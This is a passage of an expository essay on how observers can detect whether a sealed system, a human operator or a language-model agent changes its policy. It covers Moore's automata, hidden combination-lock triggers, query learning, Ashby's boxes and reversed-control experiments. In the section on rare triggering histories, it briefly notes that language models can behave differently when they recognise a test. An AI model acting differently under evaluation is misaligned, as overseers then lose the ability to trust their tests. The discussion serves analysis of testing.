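None of Riedl's measures tests whether an agent's policy changes. An agent that always guesses the middle of the remaining range makes different guesses as the game proceeds, but it follows the same rule throughout. An observer could look for adaptation by having the same group play repeatedly and checking whether it improves.

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, did this with a version of the same game. They compared several language models with records of human groups of 2 to 17 players. Each group played ten games, and the feedback alternated between "too high" or "too low" and the exact size of the error. Their study independently tests how such groups behave, but it does not replicate Riedl's results because they did not compute his information measures.

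The human groups needed about 0.9 fewer rounds with each successive game of the first kind and 0.6 fewer with each game of the second. The language-model groups showed no reliable improvement with the simpler feedback and mostly none with the exact feedback, although their prompts contained the guesses and results of all earlier games. One combination of model and prompt clearly got worse. In groups of two or three with the simpler feedback, DeepSeek-V3.1 still played better than people, averaging 6.7 rounds to their 9.3, even though it did not adapt by the test of repeated play.

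The models also tended to overcorrect. If three agents learn that their total is 12 too high and each subtracts 12, the total falls by 36. With exact feedback, the language-model groups changed their total by an average of 1.39 times the error, compared with 0.77 times for people. Some people, but no language-model agents, kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate. This was more common in large groups. Agents running on the same model sometimes made identical guesses, and mixing different models made the guesses more varied but didn't improve the results. The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may play differently.

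Maini and colleagues then trained another model, Qwen2.5-14B, to repeat its previous guess more often. The model went from almost never repeating a guess to almost always doing so. Groups using versions from the middle of training, which sometimes repeated their guess and sometimes changed it, often solved the most games. These groups coordinated better because the researchers had changed the agents' policy before play began.

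## Sealed automata and what input and output cannot settle

Maini and colleagues knew that their Qwen agents had a new policy because they had trained the agents to follow it. An observer who receives a sealed machine doesn't know this about it. In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore used thought experiments on very simple machines to work out what such an observer can learn.

### Moore's thought experiments

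A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of internal states. At each step it receives one of a fixed list of inputs, gives an output and moves to its next state. A table lists the output and the next state for every combination of state and input. The observer knows which inputs and outputs are possible, but sees neither the state nor the table. Each state amounts to a policy for that step, because it fixes the output for every input. The policy changes only when the state changes, and the table contains the selection rule.

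Two machines are indistinguishable if, from their starting states, they produce the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. Suppose each press of a button switches a lamp on or off. The machine inside could have two states, or four that it cycles through, with the lamp on in every other one. No experiment can tell these machines apart, but the difference between them never affects the lamp.

In his best-known theorem, Moore proved that after any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently later. *Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2016) restates the proof. The results fill in only part of a table, and there are always larger tables that contain the same part. For example, suppose the observer's longest test used 1,000 inputs. Take any machine that fits the results and add a counter. The new machine copies the old one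 for 1,000 inputs and then, like an alarm clock or a time bomb, does something else, such as reversing its outputs or starting to learn. A longer test would rule out this counter, but not one with a higher limit.

Most observers would prefer the machine without the counter because it is simpler. Fields allows this as a hypothesis that the next output could refute. A single output can also make the simplest model much larger. *Behaviour/structure transformations under uncertainty* (Gaines, 1976) gives the example of a system that produces the letter A 999 times and then a B. The simplest deterministic model needs only one state until the B arrives, and then it needs 1,000.

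Looking for the simplest deterministic model also goes wrong if the system is partly random. Gaines showed that such a model of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin has at least 988 states on average, although the coin has no memory. People make a similar mistake. When he had them play a game against a random opponent, they developed complex theories of it, including one that it was adapting to the players by modelling them in order to beat them.

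If the observer knows that the machine has at most *n* states, the number of possible tables is finite. With 7 states, 10 inputs and 2 outputs, a table has 70 entries with 14 possible values each, which allows about 1.7 × 10⁸⁰ tables. If two such machines ever behave differently, they do so on some sequence of fewer than 2*n* inputs. To prove this, one can group the states of both machines together by their responses to every single input, then to every pair of inputs, every triple, and so on. Each round either splits a group or changes nothing, and after a round that changes nothing, no later round will either. There are at most 2*n* groups, so the splitting ends before round 2*n*.

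An observer who can reset the automaton could therefore settle the question by trying every sequence of 2*n* − 1 inputs. With 7 states and 10 possible inputs, there are 10 trillion such sequences.

The reset matters because a test can destroy the information that the observer wants. Moore described a machine with three states, A, B and C, in which its lamp is off. Pressing button 0 lights the lamp if the machine is in A or C, and puts it in the same state either way. Pressing button 1 lights the lamp only if the machine is in C, and takes A and B to the same state. The observer can tell any two of the three states apart, but with only one copy of the machine and no reset, the observer cannot always find out which of the three it started in.

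### The combination lock

Moore used a combination lock to show that some small machines take a very long time to identify. For example, a sealed box with ten number keys might show a green light for an even digit and a red light for an odd one. Once the last six digits pressed are 502816, the box swaps the colours permanently. It needs only seven states: six to record how much of the code it has received, and one for after the swap.

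An observer who does not know about the code runs 100,000 trials. Each consists of a reset, six random digits and a seventh digit to check the colours. A single trial misses the code with probability 0.999999, so all of them miss it with probability 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If they all miss it, the log shows one fixed policy.

About 3 million random trials reduce the chance of missing the code to 5%. Trying the codes in order takes at most 1 million trials, or nearly 12 days at one trial a second. If the code has 12 digits, the box needs only 13 states, but trying the codes in order takes up to 32,000 years at that rate.

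The best test also depends on how the box works inside. Without resets, every key press completes a new run of six digits, so a string of 1,000,005 digits can contain every possible code. But that string would almost certainly fail to find the code if the box checks only the first six digits after a reset.

The same arithmetic applies to a system that starts adapting only after a rare history. Suppose a heating controller keeps fixed settings until the power fails twice in one night, and from then on adjusts them whenever the occupants correct the temperature. An observer who never cuts the power twice in one night will see a fixed controller, however many temperatures they try. After producing the right history, the observer must also correct the temperature and check whether the settings change. If that check takes 50 inputs, every trial must include them, although the controller will still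 be fixed in nearly all trials.

A history that rarely occurs in tests may still occur often when many systems are in use. If each of a million controllers has a one in a million chance of encountering it on any day, it will occur about once a day. A trigger can also be missing from tests because they are tests, as with language models that behave differently when they recognise one.

### Learning a machine by asking questions

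Computer scientists have efficient methods for building a model of an unknown automaton. The best known is L*, from *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987). It uses two kinds of query, defined in the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*. In a membership query, the learner chooses a sequence and finds out whether the automaton accepts it. For a sealed box, this means resetting the box, entering the sequence and observing the output. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete model to a "teacher", who either confirms it or supplies a sequence on which the model is wrong.

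The method works roughly as follows:

1. Keep a list of input sequences that lead to different states. At first it contains only the empty sequence.
2. Extend each sequence on the list by every possible input, and test what happens when various endings follow. If two sequences give the same outputs with every ending tried so far, treat them as leading to the same state.
3. If an extension matches nothing on the list, add it and go back to step 2.
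4. When every extension has a match, the matches form a complete table. Present it to the teacher.
5. If the teacher supplies a sequence on which the table is wrong, use it to find an ending that separates two sequences previously treated as equivalent. Then go back to step 2.

Each wrong model reveals at least one new state, so a machine with *n* states requires at most *n* models. With *m* inputs and corrections of length *c*, the number of tests grows no faster than *m* × *n*² × *c*. Doubling the number of states therefore quadruples this bound. This is polynomial growth, which is slower than exponential growth, where each additional state multiplies the work.

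For the box with the code, the first model has one state and always predicts green for even digits. The teacher replies that the model is wrong, because entering 502816 and then 2 gives a red light. This counterexample contains the code, which was the only hard part to find, and L* can then find the other six states in a few hundred tests.

A real observer has no such teacher. Moore's theorem means that membership queries can never confirm a model unless something limits the possible machines. Equivalence queries alone would eventually be enough, because the learner could propose every automaton in order of size, but *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* notes that they alone do not allow learning in polynomial time.

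In practice, researchers replace the teacher with more tests. In *Tree-Based Adaptive Model Learning*, Ferreira, van Heerdt and Silva (2022) search for errors in a model by trying random sequences. A search consisting of the 100,000 trials described above has a 90% chance of finding no errors, in which case L* stops with the one-state model.

### The cost of looking for hidden states

Engineers call the comparison of a machine with a model conformance testing. The comparison can be complete if the observer can limit how many more states the machine has than the model. Suppose the model has *n* states and the machine has at most *k* more. The standard method takes the machine to each known state, tries every sequence of *k* + 1 inputs from there, and checks which state it has reached. That requires *n* × *m*^(*k*+1) sequences, before counting the final checks. For a one-state model of a box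 with ten keys, the numbers are:

| Extra states allowed | Sequences to try |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 10 million |
| 12 | 10 trillion |

Better methods can reduce this work, but they cannot avoid its exponential growth. Any set of tests that leaves out a code will miss the box that uses that code, so a guarantee against six hidden states requires trying at least a million codes.

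The tests cannot establish the limit on the number of states, so the observer also needs another reason to believe it. The size of the machine's memory sets a limit, but one that is usually too high to be useful, since even 100 bits allow about 10³⁰ states.

### Ashby's boxes

Ashby wanted an actual black box to investigate. Fischer and Cretu (2023), in *Frictions*, describe two that he built. The first, from 1954, had four switches, four lamps, a plugboard and a crank. Each turn of the crank produced a new lamp pattern, which depended on the switches, the previous pattern and the plugboard wiring. Ashby tried to bring the lamps to patterns of his choice but often had little or no control over them.

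The second, now known as the Ashby Box, dates from the 1960s, when Ashby taught at the University of Illinois. It has two switches and two lamps, and flipping either switch changes the lamps in a way that is hard to predict. Von Foerster recalled that Ashby gave it to some graduate students one evening and asked them to figure out by morning how it worked. They were still filling in tables at six the next morning, when Ashby told them there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities.

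The box's owners have always kept its mechanism secret, but Fischer and Cretu used Ashby's number to guess its design. Two switches have four patterns, as do two lamps, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible policies. If the box moves through 52 positions with one policy each, there are 256⁵² ways to wire it, or about 1.7 × 10¹²⁵. Some stepping switches from telephone exchanges, similar to those in the homeostat, have 52 positions. The guess is attractive but uncertain. Von Foerster remembered only four inner states, which would allow no more than about 2 × 10¹⁹ tables, so either his memory or the large number is wrong.

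Fischer and Cretu built two remakes, one with 26 positions and one with 52, with a randomly chosen policy at each position. Every flip of a switch moves the mechanism forward one position. They found the remakes as unpredictable as the original.

Yet the 52-position remake is fairly easy to work out. If an observer flips one switch back and forth, the lamps repeat the same sequence every 52 flips. Someone who knows the design and flips one switch at a time can learn to predict the lamps in two passes through the cycle, or 104 flips. Two passes are enough because only two of the four switch patterns can occur at each position, and the second pass can cover the pattern the first missed. If the original works the same way, von Foerster was wrong to say that nobody could crack its code.

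The number of possible machines is therefore a poor guide to how long an observer will need. The remake passes through all its positions whatever the observer does. The lock has far fewer states, but one of them is very hard to reach.

The remake changes its policy at every flip, but it does not adapt, because its wiring fixes the order of the policies and the changes serve no standard of success. In *Learning the Ashby Box*, Cretu (2019) designs an observer that does adapt. To control a box whose structure varies, this observer uses the results of its interactions to build, take apart and rebuild its own function.

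### Machines that change during the test

L* combines the results of early and late tests. This causes no trouble if a reset undoes every change, including anything the machine has learned, because the table then includes any adaptation within a test. If a change survives the reset, the early and late results may come from different policies, and the inferred model will mix them. For example, an observer might reset a chatbot by opening a new conversation, not knowing that the operator had replaced the chatbot's underlying model overnight.

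Some algorithms work without a reset by using a homing sequence, a series of inputs whose outputs show which state the machine has reached. But they cannot return a machine to a state it has left for good, so once the lock has swapped its colours, the observer can learn nothing more about its earlier states.

Ferreira and colleagues deal with the easier case in which the observer knows when the system changes, as with numbered versions of a program. Their algorithm starts from its model of the old version, retests the sequence that led to each state, discards the states that fail the retest, and continues from the rest.

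They tested the algorithm on simulated automata that changed after 10,000 queries. The change was either a few random alterations, such as an added state or a diverted transition, or a new feature with three states. Averaged over 300 runs, the algorithm needed about 25–30% fewer queries on larger automata than the best earlier method for changing systems. But after the change, its model sometimes did not improve for a while because the random search had not yet found a sequence on which the old model failed. Smaller changes leave more of the old model to reuse but are harder to detect.

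A system that adapts by itself has no version numbers to mark when it changes. An observer can detect some changes by repeating old tests at intervals, but not changes that affect only inputs outside those tests.

### When an approximate answer is enough

Most observers do not need certainty. A model of a keypad is good enough for most purposes if it is right about nearly everything that people will type. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant made this idea precise in a framework known as "probably approximately correct" learning, and Walkinshaw (2011), in *Assessing Test Adequacy for Black-Box Systems without Specifications*, applies it to software testing. The observer chooses an acceptable error rate ε and an acceptable risk δ that the tests will mislead. If there are *H* possible models, one of them correct, the number of random tests *N* should be at least

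*N* = (ln *H* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A model that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of inputs passes one random test with probability below 1 − ε. It passes *N* independent tests with probability below (1 − ε)^*N*, which is at most e^(−ε*N*). There are at most *H* such models, so the probability that at least one of them passes every test is below *H* × e^(−ε*N*). Setting this equal to δ gives the formula.

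The number of tests grows with the logarithm of *H*, so the formula remains usable even when *H* is very large. For Ashby's 10¹²⁶ possibilities, an error rate of 1% and a risk of 5% require about 29,000 tests, provided that the observer can reset the box between them. Any model that fits all the results will then probably be within the 1% error rate, although the formula doesn't show how to find such a model.

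The formula needs a reasonable limit on the number of possible models. In one of Walkinshaw's examples, the tests are sequences of up to seven inputs from a list of three, and he counts about 1.5 × 10⁷⁷²² possible models. With an error rate and a risk of 5% each, the formula requires about 356,000 random tests. Only 3,280 such sequences exist, so trying them all would be quicker.

Random tests can also stand in for L*'s teacher. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares equivalence queries with Valiant's criterion. If a model passes enough random tests, the learner can accept it as probably approximately correct.

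The guarantee holds for the lock, but it covers only trials that begin with a reset. If the observer states the one-state model in advance, *H* is 1. After 100,000 trials without an error, the observer can say with 95% confidence that the model fails in fewer than 3 trials in 100,000, and it actually fails in about one in a million. In continuous use, without resets, a single entry of the code would make the model wrong about every later digit.

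The guarantee also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the tests. Walkinshaw points out that the tester does not need to know the distribution, but it must not change. Someone who has learned the code breaks this assumption by entering it on the first attempt, and the model fails every time for that person.

The tests must also be independent of each other, which is a problem if the system adapts. Its 500th response may depend on the previous 499, and a system that is new in the laboratory may have months of experience by the time most people use it. One remedy is to treat a whole month of use as a single test and run it on many copies. If about 3,000 copies each go through a randomly chosen month of use without starting to adapt, the observer can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would start to adapt in a month of the same kind, but this limit does not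 apply to a second month of use.

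## Human operators whose controls are reversed

An observer can change the machine a person is using and record what happens, but cannot reset the person or make 3,000 copies of them. Engineers began to study human operators as parts of a control system during the Second World War, to learn how well a gunner could aim a fast-moving gun. By the 1960s they were measuring how quickly people adapt when the controls suddenly work backwards.

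### The reversal experiment

In *Adaptive Dynamic Response Characteristics of the Human Operator in Simple Manual Control* (1964), Young, Green and colleagues had people use a stick to keep a marker on a moving target on a screen. An analogue computer between the stick and the marker multiplied the stick's movement by 1, 2, 4 or 8, in either the normal or the reversed direction. The experimenters changed the multiplier without warning, for example from 1 to −1.

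van Ham (2021), in *Adaptive Manual Control*, describes the design. Each run contained 24 changes between two settings. The computer made a change only at moments when the marker would not jump, so a jump could not give the change away. The participants had practised with all the settings and knew that changes would come. The published results cover two people.

For about half a second after the controls were reversed, the operator kept moving the stick as before, which drove the marker away from the target. The operator then reversed the stick movements, and tracking was almost normal within a second of the change, according to Young and Stark (1965) in *Biological Control Systems*. Across all the kinds of change, the main correction came after 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, and the error settled one to three seconds later.

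The target's own movement also affects the error, so the researchers averaged the error over many changes of the same kind. The average shows what the changes have in common but can hide how sudden each correction was. If an operator switches abruptly but after a slightly different delay each time, the switch looks gradual in the average.

Operators corrected soonest when the multiplier reversed and grew, which drives the marker away fastest, and latest when it reversed and shrank. Young and Stark inferred from these delays that operators respond to the size of the divergence.

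People need about half a second at best to correct for reversed controls. In one test, the stick reversed, became more sensitive and began to control the marker's acceleration, all at the same moment. The operator corrected the direction in about a second, but the marker swung back and forth for up to 20 seconds. Investigators have also found crashed aircraft with the controls hard over in the wrong direction, which suggests that the pilots never worked out what had changed.

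### Why a reversal separates a person from a servo

Suppose that the target stands still, and that the operator moves the stick at a speed proportional to the error. A simple servo could do the same. Let *e* be the error, *g* the operator's gain (how fast the stick moves for a given error) and *b* the effect of the stick on the marker, which is 1 normally and −1 after a reversal. Then the rate of change of the error is

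d*e*/d*t* = −*b* × *g* × *e*

The error shrinks if *b* × *g* is positive and grows if it is negative. If *g* is 2 per second, the error halves every 0.35 seconds with the normal stick and doubles every 0.35 seconds with the reversed one. At that rate, an error of 1 centimetre would grow to 220 metres within five seconds of a reversal. No fixed value of *g* reduces the error in both cases, so an operator who reduces it before and after the reversal must have changed the sign of *g*.

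In *Adaptive Control Theory*, Gaines used this contrast to separate open-loop from closed-loop adaptation. The servo fails after the reversal, while the person recovers. The operators' only cue was the behaviour of the marker, so they must have used the results of their own movements. Gaines wrote that the reversed servo oscillates. A servo that obeys the equation above would keep moving in one direction until it hit a stop, but one with more complicated dynamics can also swing back and forth, and neither would recover.

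The test does not separate people from machines in general. An engineer could add a rule that reverses the servo's *g* whenever the error has grown for 0.4 seconds, and the servo would recover about as fast as a person. The observer also has to record for more than 0.4 seconds, because until then the person and the simple servo make the same mistake.

### Fitting a model to the operator

Engineers wanted to predict how an operator would perform with a particular gun or aircraft, and for that they needed a fuller model. In 1944 Tustin described the operator as a linear system plus a "remnant", the part of the stick's movement that the linear system leaves unexplained. A simple version is

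*u*(*t*) = *K* × [*e*(*t* − *τ*) + *T* × *e*′(*t* − *τ*)] + *n*(*t*)

Here *u* is the stick's position, *e*′ is the rate of change of the error, *τ* is the reaction delay and *n* is the remnant. *K* sets the strength of the response, and *T* sets how far ahead the operator anticipates the error by responding to its rate of change. Fuller versions add terms that smooth the response.

The best values depend on the task. Elkind (1956), in *Characteristics of Simple Manual Control Systems*, described manual control systems as nonlinear because the operator has many modes. For example, operators used a lower gain for fast-moving targets than for slow ones. Adams and Bergeron measured pilots in a flight simulator and found that the pilot's response changed whenever any part of the control loop changed, while the behaviour of the whole loop varied much less. The adaptation shows in the stick's movements,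 but an observer who records only the target and the marker can miss it, because the pilot's adjustments keep the marker behaving in much the same way.

The remnant can hide adaptation too. If an operator's gain is 2 for half a minute and −2 for the next half minute, the best single gain for the whole minute is about 0, and nearly all of the operator's response goes into the remnant. Gaines (1974), in *The role of randomness in cybernetic systems*, warned observers against dismissing even truly random behaviour as noise, because it may be useful. He described a class of control problems that a two-state controller can always solve by acting at random, but no single deterministic finite-state controller can solve in every case.

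### Following a changing operator

To see an operator adapt, an engineer has to estimate a model of the operator repeatedly. Sheridan's early method gave one estimate every 15 seconds. It showed that operators adapted to various changes within 30 seconds, but that period covers only two estimates. Elkind and colleagues reduced the interval to five seconds. In one of their tests, the correct response was to reverse the gain and halve it. Between three and eight seconds after the change, the operator had reversed the gain but reduced it too much. In the next five seconds, the adjustment was nearly complete.

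A standard method today is recursive least squares with a forgetting factor, which updates the estimate with every sample. Take the simplest model, *u* = *g* × *e* + *n*, where *u* can be either the position or the speed of the stick. For each new pair of *e* and *u*, the engineer calculates

- new *S* = *λ* × old *S* + *e*²
- new *g* = old *g* + (*e* / new *S*) × (*u* − old *g* × *e*)

The last bracket is the difference between what the operator did and what the old estimate predicted. *S* measures how much evidence the estimate is already based on, so a larger *S* means a smaller correction. The forgetting factor *λ*, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of old samples at every step.

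With 50 samples a second and *λ* = 0.98, the estimate draws mainly on the last second. If the operator's gain jumps from 2 to −2 and the errors stay about the same size, the estimate takes 0.7 seconds to cross zero. If an operator switched abruptly half a second after the reversal, the switch would therefore look gradual, and the estimate would cross zero at 1.2 seconds. With *λ* = 0.9 the lag falls to 0.13 seconds, but the random scatter in the estimate more than doubles. Young and Stark described the same compromise between speed and stability in the analogue computers of their time, and concluded that averages of the raw error were better for the fastest changes.

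**The target has to move enough.** While the marker sits on the target, the error is zero and every value of *g* fits. The forgetting factor makes this worse because it shrinks *S*, so a slight tremor can throw the estimate far off. If the target moves in a single sine wave, the engineer can measure only the strength and timing of the response at one frequency, and two numbers are not enough to determine *K*, *T* and *τ*. People also recognise a regular wave and begin to track it almost perfectly, so the test changes the policy the engineer wants to measure. Experimenters therefore add several sine waves together so that the movement looks random.

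**The loop can bias the estimate.** In the reversal experiment, the marker's position is *b* times the stick's position, so the error *e* is the target's position minus *b* × *u*. If the target stands still, a graph of *u* against *e* is a straight line with slope −1/*b*, which depends only on the machine, whatever the operator does. The slope changes from −1 to 1 when the controls are reversed, so an engineer who mistook it for the operator's gain might wrongly conclude that the operator had adapted.

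When the target moves, the estimated gain reflects both the operator and the machine. Suppose the operator's true gain is 2, the stick works normally and there is no delay. If the target and the remnant have equal variance, ordinary least squares gives a gain of 0.5. If the target's variance is ten times as large, it gives 1.73. More data of the same kind does not remove the bias, because the remnant moves the stick and the stick moves the marker, so the error always contains part of the remnant. A reaction delay removes the bias only if the remnant is unrelated to its own value one delay earlier, which is not true of a slow drift of the hand.

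The engineer can correct for the remnant by using the target's movement, which the experimenter controls and the remnant cannot affect. The engineer measures how strongly the stick varies with the target and divides this by how strongly the error varies with the target. The remnant averages out, and the result is the true gain of 2. An observer without a record of the target cannot make this correction.

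### How operators choose a correction

Young and colleagues suggested that operators adapt by detecting a change, identifying it and then modifying their control. In 1967 Miller and Elkind turned this into a more exact selection rule, which van Ham summarises. In their rule, the operator expects each stick movement to change the marker's speed by a certain amount. If the difference between the expected and the actual change is unusually large, the operator concludes that the machine has changed and looks for a known setting that would explain what happened.

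Miller and Elkind tested the rule on three trained participants, who released a button when they noticed a change. The stick had four settings, sensitive or insensitive and normal or reversed. The rule predicted detection about 0.4 seconds too early on average, roughly the time a person might need to react and decide. When the stick became less sensitive, the participants mistook the change for a reversal almost half the time, and the rule gave the same wrong answer in most of those runs. These shared errors are better evidence for the rule than the correct identifications, because few rules would predict them, while many would predict that trained operators usually identify the change correctly.

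A rule that fits one experiment may fail in another. Phatak and Bekey used tests with an aircraft model to work out limits for the error and its rate of change, and proposed that operators detect a change when the error and its rate cross these limits. When van Ham tried the limits on six people with different machine settings, only about 1% of the reported detections agreed with them.

The participants changed their stick movements almost immediately, but sometimes took 40 or 50 seconds to press the button that signalled a change. They had little practice with such changes, and the button was on the stick they were using to track, so they may have noticed long before they pressed it. Timing the adaptation by the button alone would have placed it much too late in those cases.

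### Gaines's grades of adaptation

Gaines proposed a way to describe adaptation without a model of the operator's movements. The observer divides the record into tasks and notes only whether the learner succeeded at each one. The learner's *condition* determines whether it will succeed at the next task and what condition it will be in afterwards. The table shows five possible conditions for a learner with two tasks, tracking with a normal stick and tracking with a reversed one.

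| Condition | Given the normal stick | Given the reversed stick |
|---|---|---|
| New | Fails, becomes Normal | Fails, becomes Stuck |
| Normal | Succeeds, stays Normal | Fails, becomes Reversed |
| Reversed | Fails, becomes Normal | Succeeds, stays Reversed |
| Stuck | Fails, stays Stuck | Succeeds, stays Stuck |
| Both | Succeeds, stays Both | Succeeds, stays Both |

Gaines defined four grades:

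- A learner is **adapted** to a task if it succeeds every time when the task is repeated. The Normal learner is adapted to the normal stick.
- It is **potentially adaptive** to a set of tasks if it would eventually succeed, and keep succeeding, at whichever one the observer repeats. The New learner is potentially adaptive to both sticks.
- It is **compatibly adaptive** if it remains potentially adaptive after any sequence of the tasks. The Normal and Reversed learners are, but the New learner is not, because one session with the reversed stick leaves it Stuck.
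- It is **jointly adaptive** if, in addition, adapting to any one of the tasks eventually leaves it adapted to all of them at once. In the table, only the Both learner qualifies.

In *The Human Adaptive Controller*, Gaines (1971) gives the example of a microbe that adapts so thoroughly to a new culture that it dies when it returns to the old one. Like the New learner, the microbe is potentially but not compatibly adaptive.

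The grade depends on how the observer defines a task. If each task is a minute of tracking and the standard is the average error, half a second of mistakes has little effect on the result. A trained operator then succeeds with either stick in any order, and counts as jointly adaptive. If each task lasts one second, the same operator counts as only compatibly adaptive, because they fail the first task after every reversal and succeed at the next.

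Experimenters cannot reset a person, so finding the grade also requires testing different people. They assume that these people all began in the same condition, an assumption Gaines considered an obvious danger.

### A test with conflicting tasks

A controller can be compatibly adaptive without changing, if one policy suits every task. Gaines credits Martens with a 1959 test that rules this out. In the test, the controller must be able to adapt to either of two tasks, in any order, but the tasks conflict, so it cannot be adapted to both at once.

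Suppose each task is a single push, and the marker is to the left of the target. The operator has to push right with the normal stick and left with the reversed one. A policy that looks only at the marker and the target makes the same push in both cases, so it must fail in one of them. Researchers give language models a similar problem when they reverse the labels of the examples in a prompt.

To pass, an operator must succeed with one stick, fail when the experimenter switches to the other, and then succeed with the new one, and must do this after every switch. If the switches come at random times and nothing else reveals them, passing proves that the operator's response to the same marker position changed, that the operator's experience caused the change, and that the change improved performance. It also proves that the operator stores at least one bit of information about the past.

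Passing the test does not prove that the operator switches between policies. The fixed rule "if the last push brought the marker closer, treat the stick as before; if not, treat it as the opposite" also passes. Its inputs are the marker's present position, the last push and the effect of that push, whereas the policies that the test excludes have only the marker's present position. Gaines made the same objection to Martens. Any machine that passes must have some way to tell the tasks apart, and if the observer counts the information it uses to do so as part of the input, one fixed policy is enough.

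Making the tasks harder does not close this gap. The record contains no sign of an unexpected switch immediately after it happens, so even a policy with unlimited memory must sometimes fail on the first push. A large fixed policy and a small policy with a selection rule above it can then recover in exactly the same way.

### Adaptive or merely nonlinear?

Control engineers argued over the same point. Gaines quotes Florentin, who ended a 1962 paper on an adaptive control system by observing that the system seemed to be ordinary nonlinear feedback. At a 1963 discussion among pioneers of the field, one speaker said that 500 people would give 500 different definitions of an adaptive system.

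A simple model illustrates Florentin's point. Let *s* be 1 or −1, and let the operator move the stick at a speed of *s* × *g* × *e*, where *g* is the gain and *e* is the error. If the error has grown for half a second, *s* changes sign. An engineer can call *s* the operator's current policy, or a second variable under one unchanging rule, as Ashby did with the homeostat's switches. That rule is nonlinear because it multiplies *s* by *e*.

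As with those switches, the two-level description is useful only if *s* stays constant for long periods, and in the reversal experiments that depended partly on how often the experimenters reversed the stick. An operator needs 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to react to any movement of the target and 0.4 to 0.8 seconds to correct a reversal, so the two processes run at similar speeds. If the stick had reversed every second, there would have been no steady stretches to fit a linear model to.

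Richard Miller (1978), in *A Formal Model of the Adaptive and Discrete Control Behaviors*, objected that even Gaines's purely behavioural description requires a judgement of which performances are satisfactory, which the behaviour itself does not provide. This is true, but the observer can state the standard openly and apply it to any controller. Miller also thought that engineers needed a description of the operator's internal structure, and that the linear mathematics of most tracking studies limited the kinds of adaptation those studies could represent.

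An observer can test a proposed structure with a change the operator has not trained for, such as a stick turned 90 degrees, so that pushing it forwards moves the marker sideways. An operator who could only switch *s* between 1 and −1 would never learn to use this stick. If people do learn, the observer needs a larger set of policies or a larger fixed policy, and either must include the direction of the push.

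## The two-step choice task and inferring a learning rule from choices

Miller and Elkind's evidence was most convincing where their rule and the operators made the same unusual mistake. Psychologists look for similar evidence when they study how people and animals learn from rewards. They design tasks in which two plausible learning rules lead to opposite choices, and record what the learner does. A learning rule is a kind of selection rule because it uses experience to pick the policy for the next choice.

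### A task with two steps

In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) gave 17 people a task with 201 trials. Each trial began with a choice between two options, here called Left and Right. Left led to a pink screen on 70% of trials and a blue screen on 30%, and Right did the reverse. Each screen offered two further options, and the chosen one paid either money or nothing. The chances of payment drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so there was always something new to learn. Participants knew that each first choice led mainly to one screen and that this would not change, but they had to find out which one.

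The researchers compared two rules from reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn from rewards which actions to take. A model-free learner estimates how much reward each action has brought and repeats the ones that brought a lot. A model-based learner also plans, using knowledge of where each first choice usually leads.

Suppose a learner expects every option to give a coin half the time. It chooses Left, reaches the blue screen (a rare transition), picks an option there and receives a coin. Suppose also that both kinds of learner move an estimate halfway towards each new result, counting a coin as 1.

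- The model-free learner raises its value for Left from 0.5 to 0.75. Right is still worth 0.5, so it will probably choose Left again.
- The model-based learner raises its value for the blue option from 0.5 to 0.75. Left is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and Right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. It will probably switch to Right.

The stay probability is the share of trials on which a learner repeats its previous first choice. The two rules predict different patterns:

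| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Tends to stay | Tends to stay |
| Rare transition, reward | Tends to stay | Tends to switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to stay |

A learner shows planning when a reward raises its probability of repeating its first-stage choice more after a common transition than after a rare one. For a purely model-free learner, the difference should be zero.

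Daw and colleagues found signs of both rules. Overall, people repeated a choice more often after a reward, and the type of transition changed the effect of the reward, as planning predicts. The effect of reward was clear in 14 of the 17 people and the signature of planning was clear in 10, with 7 people showing both.

### Learners that only seem to plan

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated three learners that can produce the signature without planning.

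In the original task, planning brings little benefit. With its best settings, a simulated planner earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choices. Animals tend to abandon complicated strategies that bring so little benefit, so researchers who work with them increase the contrast between good and bad options. Akam and colleagues studied a reduced task of this kind, in which common transitions occur on 80% of trials and each of the two second-stage screens has only one option. One screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. Planning then earns a reward on 64.9% of trials, and the model-free rule on 59.4%.

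In the reduced task, an ordinary model-free learner shows the signature of planning even though it ignores the transitions. Call a first choice correct if it usually leads to the better screen. If half of all choices are correct, then 80% of the rewards after common transitions follow a correct choice, but only 20% of the rewards after rare transitions do. The learner is more often correct when it already has a strong preference, and a strong preference makes it likely to repeat the choice whatever happens next. Sorting the trials by transition and reward therefore also sorts them by the strength of the earlier preference. The false signature disappeared when Akam and colleagues included the correctness of each choice in their analysis. An experimenter knows which choices were correct, but an observer who did not set the payoffs would have to estimate it.

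The correction doesn't expose a learner that uses the last reward as a cue. By trial and error, this learner acquires the habit of choosing Left after a reward on pink or no reward on blue, and Right otherwise. After the rewarded rare transition in the example, it switches to Right, just as the planner does. Once formed, the habit stays the same however often the payoffs swap. An observer can distinguish this learner from a planner by looking at trials before the last one, which have no effect on its choices but a gradually fading effect on a planner's.

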